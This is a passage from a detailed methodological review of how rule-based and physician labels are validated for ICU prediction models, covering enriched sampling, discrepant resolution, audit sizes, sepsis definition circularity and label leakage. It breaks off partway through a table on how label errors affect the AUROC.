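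When five physicians label a training set, the differences in their labeling habits partly cancel out. A rule makes the same mistake every time the same situation arises, so all its errors may fall on one kind of patient.

### What the enriched sample does to the figures

Sampling extra events made the sensitivity estimate more precise. With 142 physician-marked respiratory events, the 95% confidence interval was 75.1% to 88.3%. A random sample of 500 stays would have contained about 51 ventilated patients, giving an interval of roughly 70% to 90%.

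However, the figures from this sample do not describe the whole database. Events were about four times as common in the sample as in the full set of stays, and sensitivity, specificity and the two predictive values cannot all stay the same when the proportion of events changes. Which of them also hold for the full set depends on how the researchers picked the stays.

If they had picked stays by the true answer, for example by randomly sampling 150 patients known to have been intubated and 350 known not to have been, the sample would still give valid estimates of sensitivity and specificity, because each is a share within one of those two groups. If they had picked stays by the rule's answer, the sample would give valid estimates of the positive and negative predictive values, which are shares within the marked and unmarked stays.

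The next table applies both assumptions to 1,000 typical stays from the full database. In the first column, 10.2% of stays truly contain a respiratory event, and in the second, the rule marks 10.2% of stays as containing one.

| Per 1,000 stays | Sensitivity and specificity carry over | Predictive values carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with a true event | 102 | 144 |
| Stays the rule marks | 155 | 102 |
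| Correct marks | 84 | 82 |
| False marks | 71 | 20 |
| Missed events | 18 | 62 |
| Positive predictive value | 54% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 82% | 57% |

Under the first assumption, almost half the respiratory labels in the database would be wrong. Under the second, most of the labels would be right, but the rule would miss more than 40% of events. The same calculation for haemodynamic events, whose share is 14.4%, gives a positive predictive value of 50% under the first assumption and a sensitivity of 71% under the second.

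Jeddah and colleagues picked stays by the rule's own presumed events, so the second column is closer to their design. It is still only an illustration, and two effects suggest that the true sensitivity is above 57%. First, some of the unmarked stays in the respiratory table had no presumed event at all, while others were included because of a haemodynamic event. Patients in the second group were sicker and probably more likely to need a tube, and they made up a much larger part of the sample than of the database. Second, some of the 25 misses may be events that the rule did mark, but more than an hour away from the physician's time. Such a miss occurs in a marked stay, so it should not be scaled up with the unmarked stays.

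The researchers could settle this by weighting each sampled stay by the number of stays it represents. The database has 7,386 ventilated patients and 10,429 who received vasopressors. If the three groups were built from those counts, at least 54,835 stays had neither event, and each of the 167 or so sampled from them represents about 330. Each stay sampled from the respiratory group represents at most about 44. Ten missed intubations in the no-event group would therefore represent about 3,300 in the database, compared with at most about 440 for ten in the respiratory group. The published table pools the groups, so readers cannot apply the weights to it.

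Enrichment also affects how to interpret overall agreement. Jeddah and colleagues report 89.4% agreement for respiratory events. In their sample, a rule that never marked an event would agree with the physicians on only 72% of stays, so their figure does show that the rule worked there. In the full database, where events are rarer, such a rule would agree on about 90% of stays, slightly more than the reported figure. If Jeddah and colleagues' rule ran on the full database, its overall agreement would rise to about 91% under either assumption, while kappa would fall from 0.74 to about 0.6.

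The US Food and Drug Administration discourages researchers from reporting overall agreement or kappa alone in its 2007 guidance on studies of diagnostic tests, and a labelling rule is checked in the same way as a test. The agency also warns of spectrum bias, in which a study leaves out some kinds of patient, typically the intermediate cases that are hardest to judge, and sensitivity and specificity look better than they would in practice. The patients sampled by Jeddah and colleagues were sicker than those in the database overall, although difficult cases were not left out on purpose. Hospital staff recorded a death for 22.6% of the sampled patients, compared with 11.9% overall, and the median stay was 114 hours instead of 59. A rule may work better or worse in patients with longer and denser records, so sensitivity and specificity might not carry over to the whole database, even from a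 sample picked by the true answer.

A hospital that later adopts the rule usually doesn't know its predictive values on the hospital's own patients, and has to assume that sensitivity and specificity are similar to those in the original study. That is reasonable if its patients and charting resemble the study's. Jeddah and colleagues had not tested their rule in a separate hospital system, and a rule that depends on particular combinations of chart entries may well perform differently where nurses fill in different fields.

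### How close in time the labels must be

Jeddah and colleagues chose a 60-minute window because staff often enter events after they happen. Monitors and ventilators record automatically, but a nurse may chart an intubation at the end of the shift. The rule used only entries with a specific time, whereas a physician could also use a summary note with an approximate time.

A mismatch in time counts as two errors. If the rule places an intubation at 14:00 and the physician places it at 15:10, the rule's label becomes a false positive and the physician's becomes a missed event, although both describe the same intubation. If five of the 25 misses arose this way, a wider matching window would turn those five misses and five false positives into five matches, raising sensitivity from 82.4% to 85.9% and positive predictive value from 80.1% to 83.6%.

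Widening the window until the agreement figures look good would hide errors in the onset time, which is part of the label. An error of an hour would matter for CLEWICU, a commercial program that predicts when intensive care patients will need vasopressors or inotropes. According to a regulatory summary that Innolitics reproduces, its correct alerts came a median of 3.0 hours before the event, and a quarter came less than 1.6 hours before. If the labelled onset were an hour late, a two-hour warning would appear to be a three-hour one. Researchers can avoid the problem by setting the window before they see the results and reporting agreement at several widths, such as 15 minutes, one hour and three hours.

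With sepsis, the gap between two onset times can be much longer. In *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Early Prediction*, a physician set the onset for each septic patient from the full record, while a program set it at the first 2-point rise in SOFA. The researchers report that their model detected sepsis at least 48 hours before the physician's onset in 21 of the 44 patients whose sepsis began in hospital. They count this gap as early warning, whereas Jeddah and colleagues would have counted a gap of 70 minutes as two errors. Some of these alerts may have been early warnings, but the researchers tested the model at the SOFA rise, which can also come from surgery, bleeding or a drug. If an organ problem two days earlier had nothing to do with the infection, the alert was a false alarm in a patient who later developed sepsis.

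### Gaps in the drug record

Most of the 52 false haemodynamic marks came from gaps in the vasopressor records. Hospitals usually record a running vasopressor every hour, but sometimes the entries stopped for several hours, up to 12, and then resumed. The notes did not make clear whether staff had paused the drug. The rule marked a new start after a gap of six hours or more, but the physicians often treated the two periods as one continuous infusion and marked nothing.

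Jeddah and colleagues list these among the experts' tagging errors, because both the rule and the reviewers were expected to treat a drug that resumes after a gap as newly started. But they accept that the drug may have continued through the gap. In that case, the physicians were right, and the rule labelled a patient as deteriorating when nothing had changed. A model trained on such labels would learn to predict deterioration in patients on a steady dose with missing entries.

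This reading conflicts with a sensible principle in the paper, that the goal is to align the rule with how reviewers understand the data rather than the reverse. The researchers suggest merging drug periods and compensating for gaps when patients temporarily leave the unit. For the vasopressor cases, the principle would mean changing the rule, for example to require an explicit stop order or a recorded dose of zero before counting a new start. The researchers would then need a new sample to measure the changed rule, because they had already used the first 500 stays to find the original rule's faults.

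### Re-examining only the disagreements

The researchers then re-examined the stays on which the rule and the physicians disagreed. They found four mistakes among the physicians' respiratory labels: two patients on long-term intermittent ventilation whom staff had put back on the ventilator, one event within the first six hours, and one trial of spontaneous breathing. They conclude that agreement would probably be higher after allowing for such mistakes. If all four were among the rule's 25 misses, removing them would raise its sensitivity from 82.4% to 84.8%.

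The corrections may be right, but this procedure can only raise agreement, because rechecking can turn a disagreement into a match and the researchers didn't recheck the matches. If they had decided each of the 54 disagreements about respiratory events by tossing a coin, about 27 would have been settled in the rule's favor, and overall agreement would have risen from 89.4% to 94.7%.

The FDA calls this practice discrepant resolution and tells researchers not to use it to estimate sensitivity or specificity, even when the second look comes from a true reference standard. When the rule and the physician agree, both may be wrong, for instance because a nurse charted an intubation in the wrong patient's record. According to the guidance, a valid estimate requires that the second look use a reference standard and include at least some of the cases where the rule and the physician agree.

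A panel can review all the disagreements and only a random sample of the agreements. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* develops a method for estimating sensitivity, specificity and their confidence intervals from this design, which Meier had suggested in 1998. For the respiratory events, a panel could review all 54 disagreements and 50 of the 456 agreements, so each reviewed agreement would stand for about nine. If the panel found one of the 50 to be wrong, the researchers would estimate that about nine of the 456 were wrong and add those errors to the ones found among the disagreements.

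Re-examining cases is still useful for improving a rule because it shows where and why the rule fails. Jeddah and colleagues would not have found the problem with vasopressor gaps without it. Researchers can keep both benefits by publishing the original table as the measure of performance and describing the re-examined cases separately.

### Reviewing only the flagged cases

If physicians review only the stays that a rule or code has marked, their labels can be used to estimate the positive predictive value but provide no information about missed cases. This design saves time because each marked stay is likely to be a true case, and physicians don't have to review the many patients without the condition.

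The 2025 sepsis model was tested on 5,270 stays from a hospital in Valenciennes, France. The reviewer read only the stays with a billing code, and only the 121 confirmed cases counted as sepsis. Against these labels, the model had a sensitivity of 84.5%, a specificity of 98.7% and a positive predictive value of 61.0%. It therefore raised alarms in about 168 stays, of which about 102 were confirmed cases and about 66 counted as false alarms. Some of those 66 may have been sepsis cases that had no billing code and so were never reviewed.

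If billing codes at Valenciennes caught 38% of sepsis cases, as in the German chart review by Schwarzkopf and colleagues, the test set would contain about 318 septic patients, 197 of them labelled as healthy. The model's sensitivity would then be between 32% (102 of 318), if none of its 66 false alarms were septic patients the codes had missed, and 53% (168 of 318), if all of them were. Its positive predictive value would be between 61% and 100%. French coding may be better or worse than German coding, and the two studies selected patients differently, so these numbers only illustrate how far the reported 84.5% could be from the truth. A physician could have narrowed the range by reading a random sample of, say, 300 unflagged stays.

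The researchers argue that using a single reviewer made the labels consistent, and that being certain about the positive cases mattered more than finding all of them. For training, a smaller but cleaner set of positives may be a reasonable trade-off. In a test set, however, missing cases distort the measured performance, and with only one reviewer, nobody can tell whether that reviewer made the same mistake throughout.

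The FDA guidance describes a closely related fault in studies of diagnostic tests, where researchers decide whether to run a further reference test based on the new test's result. The reference then tends to be biased towards the new test. Jeddah and colleagues avoided this by including stays without a presumed event and hiding the rule's labels from the reviewing physicians, who could then find events that the rule had missed.

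### Who does the checking

Jeddah and colleagues list affiliations with Clew Medical, the Israeli company that makes CLEWICU, as well as with universities and a hospital. They report no potential conflict of interest. Several of the researchers behind the French sepsis model work for Previa Medical, which developed it.

The FDA cleared CLEWICU in January 2021. According to the clearance summary, the company behind it first developed a "tagging system" and validated it against physician readers. It then used the system's labels as the true answers for training its models and for measuring their performance on stays from a different health system, WakeMed in North Carolina. The summary does not state that this was the rule Jeddah and colleagues tested, though the procedure and the haemodynamic event are the same. Measured against these labels, the model found 60.6% of haemodynamic events, and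 22.3% of its alerts were correct.

Physicians' judgements were therefore used only to check the rule, and the model's alerts were then scored against the rule. If the rule labels a resumed drug as new, and the model has learned to do the same, the test counts the model's mistake as a success. A company has an interest in a rule passing its check, because all later work depends on it.

The figures may still be correct. Jeddah and colleagues used blinded reviewers and published their counts, which limits how much a researcher with a stake in the result can influence it. Such a researcher has more influence over choices such as the width of the time window, the definition of a new event and whether to re-examine disagreements. Researchers can remove much of the doubt by writing down those choices in advance, or by having physicians not employed by the company do the review.

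Before the FDA (2024) cleared a retrained version, the company tested it on stays from the University of Massachusetts and the Boston database. Only 12% and 10% of its alerts were correct, although its sensitivity was slightly higher than before, at 63% and 69%. The clearance summary allows the company to adjust its target positive predictive value according to how common the event is.

### How many labels an audit needs

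Many projects lack the resources for 500 double-checked stays, so a physician reviews a small sample of the rule's labels instead. Polisetty and Godavarthi (2026) did this in *Clinical temporal relation extraction with long-context transformers* for labels that a program had made from discharge summaries in two versions of the Boston database. The program found dates and phrases such as "yesterday" or "postoperative day 2", converted them to calendar dates, and labelled the order of 369,024 pairs of events as before, after, same day, or unresolved.

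One physician reviewed 200 of these pairs and judged 160 of the labels correct, or 80.0% (95% confidence interval 73.9% to 85.0%). If the 200 pairs were representative, that interval would correspond to about 55,000 to 96,000 wrong labels in the whole dataset. The researchers advise against treating 80.0% as an exact figure for the whole dataset.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for the physician's mistakes. A second reader might have accepted 150 labels or 170. The physician could also see the program's labels, which tends to raise agreement.

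A pooled figure can also hide poor performance in a rare category. Only 8% of the pairs carried the label "after", so a random sample of 200 pairs would contain about 16 with that label. If the physician accepted 13 of those 16, the interval for that category would run from 57% to 93%, too wide to tell a good rule from a poor one. To judge each category, a project has to sample each one separately and, when calculating the overall figure, weight the results by how common each category is.

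Polisetty and Godavarthi also examined 120 cases in which their trained models disagreed with the program's labels. They attributed 72 (60%) mainly to possible errors in the labels and 42 (35%) to problems such as laboratory values or drug ratios that the program had misread as dates. The researchers note that these shares do not estimate the error rate in the whole dataset, because they drew the cases only from disagreements. This sample excluded any wrong labels that the models had learned to reproduce.

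Some audits are much smaller, with a few dozen records. If a reviewer reads 35 records and finds no errors, the error rate may still be well above zero. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* randomly chosen records would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is the one for which this chance is 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 35 records, this gives about 8%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of records.

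| Records reviewed, no errors found | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 35 | 8.2% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Even these limits can mislead when the condition is rare, because most records in a random sample are easy negatives. Suppose that 10% of stays contain an event and that a rule misses half of them but makes no other errors. Its error rate over all stays is 5%, and a check of 35 random records would find no errors about one time in six. To estimate the sensitivity of a rule like the respiratory one to within 5 percentage points, a project needs about 230 true events. At the rate of ventilation in the Massachusetts database, that means reading more than 2,200 randomly chosen stays, or a smaller enriched sample with separate counts for each sampling group so that researchers can weight them.

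## Sepsis: bedside diagnosis, consensus criteria and the problem of circularity

Reviewers usually check a rule by reading the record after the patient has left. In Mannheim, Germany, the senior intensivists treating the patients instead recorded each patient's diagnosis every day for a year. Lindner and colleagues used these labels in *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions* to test the consensus criteria for sepsis. Researchers from the same group also argued that a model trained on rule-based labels may learn only the rule.

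### A diagnosis for every patient at two o'clock

The survey ran from July 2016 to July 2017 in a 22-bed surgical intensive care unit. At 2 p.m. each day, the senior physician on duty filled in a ten-item questionnaire on a tablet for every patient. The main item was the working diagnosis, chosen from five options: neither SIRS nor sepsis, SIRS, sepsis, severe sepsis or septic shock. Other items covered suspected infection, the site of any infection, failing organs and problems with circulation. The physicians completed 7,291 questionnaires for 798 stays, about 92% of those due.

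The physicians marked a site of infection in 95.1% of the ratings with a sepsis diagnosis, compared with 22.0% of the SIRS ratings and 10.6% of the ratings with neither. They recorded an operation or another measure to remove the source of infection about ten times as often with sepsis as without it. This is evidence that the physicians used the categories consistently, but not that each diagnosis was right, because the same physician answered all the questions in each rating.

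### Agreement on sepsis but not on infection

On six days, a second intensivist rated the same patients on paper, which gave paired ratings for 126 patients from three physicians. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure related to kappa, was 0.94 both for the choice between sepsis and no sepsis (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.0) and for the five ordered categories. Physicians had agreed far less in the survey by Rhee's team, which used written cases.

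The Mannheim physicians were better placed to agree than the survey physicians because they worked in the same unit, saw the same patients and knew which treatment their colleagues had chosen. The working diagnosis stayed the same from one day to the next in 82.7% of cases, so a physician who knew yesterday's diagnosis had a good chance of matching today's. Being surveyed may also have brought their views closer together. Of six senior intensivists interviewed afterwards, four reported more regular discussion of patients at shift changes, and five said the survey had influenced their own assessments and treatment decisions. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that working in a single unit may have inflated the agreement.

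Agreement on whether the physician suspected an infection was only slight. The researchers conclude that suspicion of infection is an unclear clinical concept and therefore a poor foundation for a definition of sepsis, but the poor agreement may come largely from the wording of the question. The physicians answered yes in only 5.7% of the septic shock ratings, although they marked a site of infection in 96.9% of them. Many must have taken the question to mean an infection not yet confirmed. Fewer than 6% of all answers were yes, which also tends to lower alpha. The result also concerns the physicians' stated suspicion, whereas Sepsis-3 infers suspicion from orders.

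### How the consensus criteria performed

Lindner and colleagues then applied Sepsis-3 and the older definition based on signs of inflammation to the electronic records of the same patients. They used the same pairing of antibiotic and culture orders to identify a suspected infection under both definitions.

When the researchers asked only whether a patient had sepsis at any point in the stay, both definitions had a sensitivity of about 70% and a specificity of about 92% against the physicians' judgment. The physicians' category "sepsis" followed the older definition and could include infections without organ dysfunction, which Sepsis-3 does not count. But this mismatch explains little of the gap, because the sensitivity of Sepsis-3 was still only 72.6% when the researchers counted only severe sepsis and septic shock as true cases.

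Both definitions did worse at finding the onset. The researchers counted a match only if the definition placed the onset within the 24 hours before the first bedside diagnosis of sepsis. An onset after that diagnosis counted as a miss. An onset more than 24 hours before it counted as a false positive, as did any onset in a patient whom the physicians never considered septic. By this measure, sensitivity was about 55% and specificity about 83%.

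The physicians may have made some of these errors. If a patient had been septic for 30 hours before anyone recognised it, the rule was right but its result was still counted as a false positive. The physicians also gave only one diagnosis a day, so a patient first labelled septic at 2 p.m. on Tuesday could have become septic at any time since 2 p.m. on Monday. *Ensembling Neural Networks for Improved Prediction and Privacy in Early Diagnosis* (2022), which also uses the questionnaire, therefore sets the onset at 2 a.m., halfway between the two ratings.

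Sensitivity for onset was lower for the 109 patients who developed sepsis in the unit (29% to 38%) than for those who already had it on admission (59% to 66%). An early-warning model for intensive care has to predict the cases that develop in the unit, for which the rule's labels were less accurate.

### Why antibiotic and culture orders decide the label

The two definitions marked almost exactly the same patients (alpha 0.957), even though one is based on inflammation and the other on organ dysfunction. Nearly every patient in this unit met both thresholds, with or without sepsis, so the label depended on whether infection was suspected. The next table, calculated from the published counts, compares the 3,911 daily ratings of sepsis, severe sepsis or septic shock with the 3,262 ratings of SIRS or of neither SIRS nor sepsis.

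| | Ratings with sepsis | Ratings without sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| SOFA score of 2 or more | 98.5% | 89.5% |
| Antimicrobial treatment | 81.9% | 15.7% |
| Blood culture | 25.7% | 21.1% |

Sepsis made up 55% of these ratings and 57% of those with a SOFA score of 2 or more, so the score added almost no information. Sepsis made up 86% of the ratings with antimicrobial treatment. Blood cultures did little to separate the groups, and patients with SIRS had them more often (27.0%) than patients with plain sepsis (20.8%).

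SOFA measures how ill a patient is, whatever the cause, so patients in a surgical unit can easily score points without infection. A ventilated patient after a brain haemorrhage, for example, can score for consciousness and breathing. Physicians gave drugs to support the circulation, which also adds points, in 36.7% of the SIRS ratings. Centner, Schoettler and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of different consensus definition criteria on sepsis diagnosis*, studied 791 patients in the same unit and found a SOFA score of 2 or more in 99% of infected patients and 88% of the others. Requiring a rise of 2 points separated the groups better, but 58% of uninfected patients still met that requirement, compared with 77% of infected ones. The score also predicted death better in uninfected patients (AUROC 0.85) than in infected ones (0.75).

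The rule can therefore fail when orders don't match the diagnosis. A patient who receives preventive antibiotics and has a culture taken for a fever after surgery usually counts as a case, because the SOFA step rarely excludes them. The rule also misses septic patients without a matching pair of orders, and this requirement excluded 16.6% of the stays in which the physicians had diagnosed sepsis. Some of these patients may have started antibiotics before they reached the unit, so the intensive care record would lack the first order.

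### Learning the rule instead of the disease

A label is circular when the model receives the measurements that define it. If a rule marks liver dysfunction whenever bilirubin exceeds 1.2 mg/dL, a model with bilirubin among its inputs only has to learn that threshold. It will score almost perfectly on any test patients labelled by the same rule, without learning anything about liver dysfunction beyond the rule.

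Schamoni, Lindner and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction*, illustrate circularity with a seesaw. Testing the law of balance on a seesaw requires knowing the riders' weights. If the riders are weighed on a beam balance, the readings are valid only if the law of balance is true, so the test is circular. A spring scale avoids this because it works on a different principle. For sepsis, Schamoni and colleagues propose the physician's judgement as the independent measurement.

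Some models of septic shock have used temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white cell count both to assign labels and as inputs. Training tends to give such a model high weights for the signs in the definition. The model's score is then a poor measure of how well it recognises the disease, and the model is unlikely to reveal a new warning sign. This circularity was possible in most of the field at the time. *False perfection in machine prediction* (Hagmann and Riezler, 2021) cites a review of 22 sepsis prediction studies, all but one of which took their labels from rules.

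### A test for circularity

Hagmann and Riezler also devised a test of whether some of the inputs determine the label. It uses a generalized additive model (GAM), which predicts the label as a sum of separate curves, one for each input:

prediction = f₁(bilirubin) + f₂(liver enzymes) + f₃(cardiac output) + …

Researchers can plot each curve to see what that input contributes. To measure how well the whole model fits, Hagmann and Riezler use

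D² = 1 − (deviance of the model / deviance of a constant prediction)

For a numerical label, the deviance is the sum of squared errors, up to a scaling factor. A D² of 100% means that the model reproduces every label, and 0% means that it does no better than always predicting the average.

1. Fit a GAM to every combination of candidate inputs and look for a D² close to 100%. If several combinations reach it, choose the simplest model.
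2. Fit a GAM to all the inputs together. If the inputs chosen in step 1 determine the label, the curves for all the others will be flat at zero.

The researchers tried this on measurements from 620 Mannheim patients, with the liver part of the SOFA score as the label. Bilirubin alone gave a D² of 100%, and its curve had steps at the thresholds in the SOFA definition. Without bilirubin, four other measurements reached 26%, and all four contributed. When bilirubin was added back, their curves went flat. For the kidney score, creatinine and urine output together reached 95%, compared with 25% without them. The kidney score uses the worse of these two measurements, which a sum of curves cannot reproduce exactly.

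The test also works on a finished model whose training data are secret. Hagmann and Riezler trained a neural network that predicted the liver score from all 45 inputs with 98.1% accuracy. They then fitted GAMs to the network's predictions instead of the true labels. Bilirubin alone reproduced those predictions with a D² of 99%. A hospital could check a commercial model the same way if it can run the model on its own patients.

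*Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* measured how a similar network performs when the defining measurement, bilirubin, is missing. The network was 97% accurate with bilirubin. When the researchers withheld bilirubin from the test data, the network gave a liver score of zero for 99.7% of the measurements, and its accuracy fell to 76.3%, roughly the share of true zeros. This matters outside intensive care, where doctors often do not order a bilirubin test. A network trained without bilirubin was also only about 76% accurate, no better than answering zero every time.

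The same paper applied the test to the full Sepsis-3 label. Suspected infection alone gave a fit of 98%, while SOFA, white cells, sodium, cardiac output and C-reactive protein (CRP, a marker of inflammation) together gave 6%. When the inputs included suspected infection, even the SOFA curve was flat. These results agree with the questionnaire data.

In all these experiments, the label describes the same moment as the inputs, and calculating a patient's current liver score doesn't require a neural network. The researchers also tested networks they had built themselves, not published early-warning models. The experiments therefore show that circularity can produce near-perfect scores, but not how much it contributed to the results of any particular warning system.

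### Forecasting a rule is not a tautology

An early-warning model has the harder task of forecasting the label. If a patient's bilirubin will rise tonight, the model cannot get the label by applying a threshold to this morning's values. Forecasting the rise is useful even if bilirubin defines the label.

In *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler (2025) trained language models to work through the SOFA and Sepsis-3 rules step by step on records from MIMIC-III. A small model with 8 billion parameters applied the rules to the first 24 hours of a stay almost without error. It did worse when it had to forecast the next 24 hours of measurements before applying the rules, as did every other model they tried. They conclude that the difficulty lies in forecasting. Riezler also co-wrote the papers on circularity, so the group that raised the problem accepts that predicting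 a rule's future result is a real task.

This reply covers only the part of the label that is still in the future when the model makes its prediction. Suppose a patient's SOFA score rises by 2 at 06:00 after an operation, and a doctor orders a culture at 14:00 and an antibiotic at 16:00. The patient meets Sepsis-3 because the rise came less than 48 hours before the suspected infection. If a researcher dates onset by the suspected infection, onset is at 14:00, and a model that raises an alarm at 10:00 gets credit for a four-hour warning. But the organ dysfunction was already among the model's inputs, so it only had to forecast that a doctor would order a culture and an antibiotic. This may be the usual situation in a unit where nearly every patient has a SOFA score of 2 or more.

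The sepsis definition in Staniek and colleagues' experiment instead requires the antibiotic and the culture to start within the first 24 hours, leaving only the SOFA rise to forecast.

Carrying old values forward also bases part of the label on earlier data. If the SOFA score at 20:00 still uses a platelet count from 06:00, a model running at 14:00 already has that part of the label. Researchers can check for both effects by counting how many of the label's components were in the record at the time of each prediction.

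### Predicting the physicians' diagnosis

Schamoni and colleagues avoided the rule by training models on the bedside diagnoses. They used 620 patients, 200 of whom developed sepsis on their second day in the unit or later. The inputs were 42 measurements, age, sex and the ten most common existing conditions, but not antibiotic or culture orders. The researchers trained a linear model and a neural network with two hidden layers on pairs of snapshots, teaching them to give the higher score to the snapshot from the day before a sepsis diagnosis. They tested the models on each of ten groups of 62 patients after training on the others. The table shows the AUROC at different times before the diagnosis.

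| Time before diagnosis | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.833 | 0.837 |
| 8 hours | 0.804 | 0.813 |
| 12 hours | 0.807 | 0.815 |
| 24 hours | 0.670 | 0.670 |

Across the period from 12 to 8 hours before diagnosis, the network reached 0.817. Two earlier models with rule-based labels had reported 0.83 over a similar period, though the researchers caution that the results are not directly comparable. They conclude that a small set of expert labels can produce a competitive model, which is reasonable for predictions up to 12 hours ahead. At 24 hours, the network's 95% confidence interval ran from 0.614 to 0.726. The training data contained few examples from that early, because the researchers took their sepsis snapshots from the last 24 hours before diagnosis.

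The researchers intended the linear model's weights to show what can be discovered without a circular label. CRP had the highest weight and platelet count the second highest. A high platelet count was a warning sign in this model, whereas SOFA gives points for a low one. The researchers call this a potentially surprising discovery and cite a laboratory explanation for it.

Length of stay may be a simpler explanation for the platelet finding. Platelet counts often climb in the second week after an operation. The patients with sepsis had spent an average of 7.4 days in the unit before their first diagnosis, whereas half of the patients without sepsis had left within about two days. High platelet counts may therefore partly identify patients with longer stays. Comparing patients on the same day of their stay would be a better test of the finding. The model also gave creatinine a negative weight,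 as if kidney failure protected against sepsis. However, its inputs included urea and the ratio of urea to creatinine, and when three inputs overlap, the weight of one has little meaning alone.

### What the kappa of 0.34 means

Schamoni and colleagues also compared the bedside diagnoses with Sepsis-3 labels calculated by a program. The two agreed only weakly when matched day by day, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.34. One objection to the expert labels is that physicians know the official definitions and may simply apply them. Hagmann and Riezler argue that, with agreement this low, any circularity in the labels must be minimal.

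The low kappa shows that the physicians were not copying Sepsis-3, but part of the disagreement is probably about which days a patient had sepsis, not which patients had it. For whole stays, Lindner and colleagues report an alpha of 0.63 to 0.65 between the criteria and the physicians. In the group's computed labels, a sepsis episode ends with the 72-hour infection window unless new antibiotics or cultures extend it, whereas a physician can keep diagnosing sepsis for weeks. These different end dates lower the kappa without making the physicians' diagnoses any more independent of Sepsis-3.

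The papers also differ on what the researchers told the physicians. Schamoni and colleagues report telling them to rely on their expert knowledge and not to follow the guidelines strictly. Lindner and colleagues report that the physicians received no written or verbal instructions, particularly for the working diagnosis. *Ensembling Neural Networks for Improved Prediction and Privacy in Early Diagnosis* is closer to the first account, since it describes asking for a diagnosis based on experience and personal opinion and not purely on clinical criteria.

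All three papers describe the same questionnaire, and the first two report the same alpha of 0.94, so those two cannot both be right about the instructions. The earlier paper may be referring to the conversations in which the researchers and physicians designed the questionnaire together, but none of the papers explains the difference. The difference affects how to interpret the kappa. If the researchers asked the physicians to depart from the guidelines, that request caused some of the disagreement with Sepsis-3, and physicians without instructions might have agreed with the rule more often.

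### Treatment, and the limits of one surgical unit

Bedside labels may be circular too, because the senior physician who chose the diagnosis at 2 p.m. was also responsible for treatment. The diagnosis may then be a record of the treatment decision, much like the orders that Sepsis-3 uses.

Treatment apparently did not fully determine the diagnosis, because in 512 ratings without sepsis the patient was receiving antimicrobials, perhaps for a local infection or as a precaution. Schamoni and colleagues also excluded drug orders from their model, so it had no direct information about treatment. But the physicians could see most of the measurements that the model used. CRP had the highest weight, and clinicians commonly check it when they suspect an infection. The model may therefore have learned what persuades a Mannheim physician to diagnose sepsis. That can still be useful if the model predicts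 the diagnosis before the physician makes it. To find cases that the treating physicians missed, the researchers would need a second diagnosis from someone who did not treat the patient and did not know the treatment.

Nearly half of the stays (47.8%) were neurosurgical, and fewer than 2% came from internal medicine. The researchers report that the patients' age, length of stay and mortality resembled those in other Western European units. They argue that SIRS is not milder than sepsis, because 19.5% of patients whose worst diagnosis was SIRS died in intensive care, compared with 5.9% of those whose worst diagnosis was sepsis. But this difference came from the neurosurgical patients, among whom 29.8% of those with SIRS died, compared with none of the 19 with sepsis. Among the other patients, mortality was 9.4% with SIRS and 9.1% with sepsis.

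SOFA probably adds little to the label in other intensive care units as well. The Pennsylvania and Dutch figures are consistent with this, although they cover only patients with a suspected infection. The finding does not apply to ordinary wards.

### Whether the practice persists

*Artificial intelligence based predictive models for early sepsis detection* (González Garcés, Valencia García and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 intensive care studies published up to June 2025. Several used scores such as SOFA or the SIRS criteria as labels, as inputs or to select patients. Multiple studies included signs of established organ dysfunction among the inputs shortly before the labelled onset, so their models may have detected sepsis already under way. The review sorts the studies into true prediction, detection near onset and unclear cases, but does not publish the number in each group or formally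 rate the studies' risk of bias. It is good evidence that circular designs persist, but it cannot show how common they are.

*AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* found a pooled AUROC of 0.913 across 34 studies, with a plausible range of 0.660 to 0.983 for a model tested in a new setting. Models that predicted sepsis more than four hours ahead had a pooled AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.894 for those that predicted it within four hours. Predictions normally get worse the further ahead they are made, as they did in Mannheim. One possible reason they did not here is that many models already had part of the label among their inputs. This evidence of circularity is indirect and weak, because the two groups of studies used different patients and methods and the difference was well within the uncertainty.

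Some researchers now remove the most obvious overlap. *Early prediction of sepsis in the ICU*, a June 2026 study of MIMIC-III data, dropped the total SOFA score from its inputs "to eliminate label leakage". Yet the ten most important remaining inputs included the coma score, mean arterial pressure and vasopressor use, all used to calculate SOFA. A model given most of the components of a score can approximate the total.

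*Explainable machine learning for diagnosing severe Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia in children* (August 2026) takes a stricter approach, removing every variable that overlapped with the outcome definition before splitting the data or training a model. Applied to Sepsis-3, this would remove blood pressure, oxygen levels, creatinine and consciousness, which any physician would want to consider when judging whether a patient is deteriorating. The score would be more trustworthy, but the model would probably be less useful.

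Researchers who want to keep these inputs can train the model with and without them and report both results. They can also compare the model with a program that applies the rule to each patient's latest values and assumes those values will not change. If the model barely outperforms that program, it has learned little beyond the rule.

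## What wrong labels do to training and to measured performance

A model trained on wrong labels learns to predict something other than the condition. Wrong labels in the test set also make the model's measured performance differ from its true performance, even if it recognises the condition perfectly. These problems usually occur together because researchers tend to split one dataset into training and test sets, so the same rule produces the errors in both.

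### The AUROC against imperfect labels

The AUROC compares a random case with a random non-case, but when the labels contain errors, the measured AUROC compares a random patient labelled positive with a random patient labelled negative. Let *A* be the true AUROC, *a* the share of patients labelled positive who do not have the condition (1 minus the labels' positive predictive value), and *b* the share of patients labelled negative who do (1 minus the labels' negative predictive value). Each pair is then one of four kinds, depending on whether each patient's label is correct.

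| Marked patient | Unmarked patient | Share of pairs | Chance that the marked patient scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | Non-case | (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) | *A* |
| Non-case | Non-case | *a*(1 − *b*) | 1/2 |
| Case | Case | (1 − *a*)*b* | 1/2 |
| Non-case | Case | *ab* | 1 − *A* |

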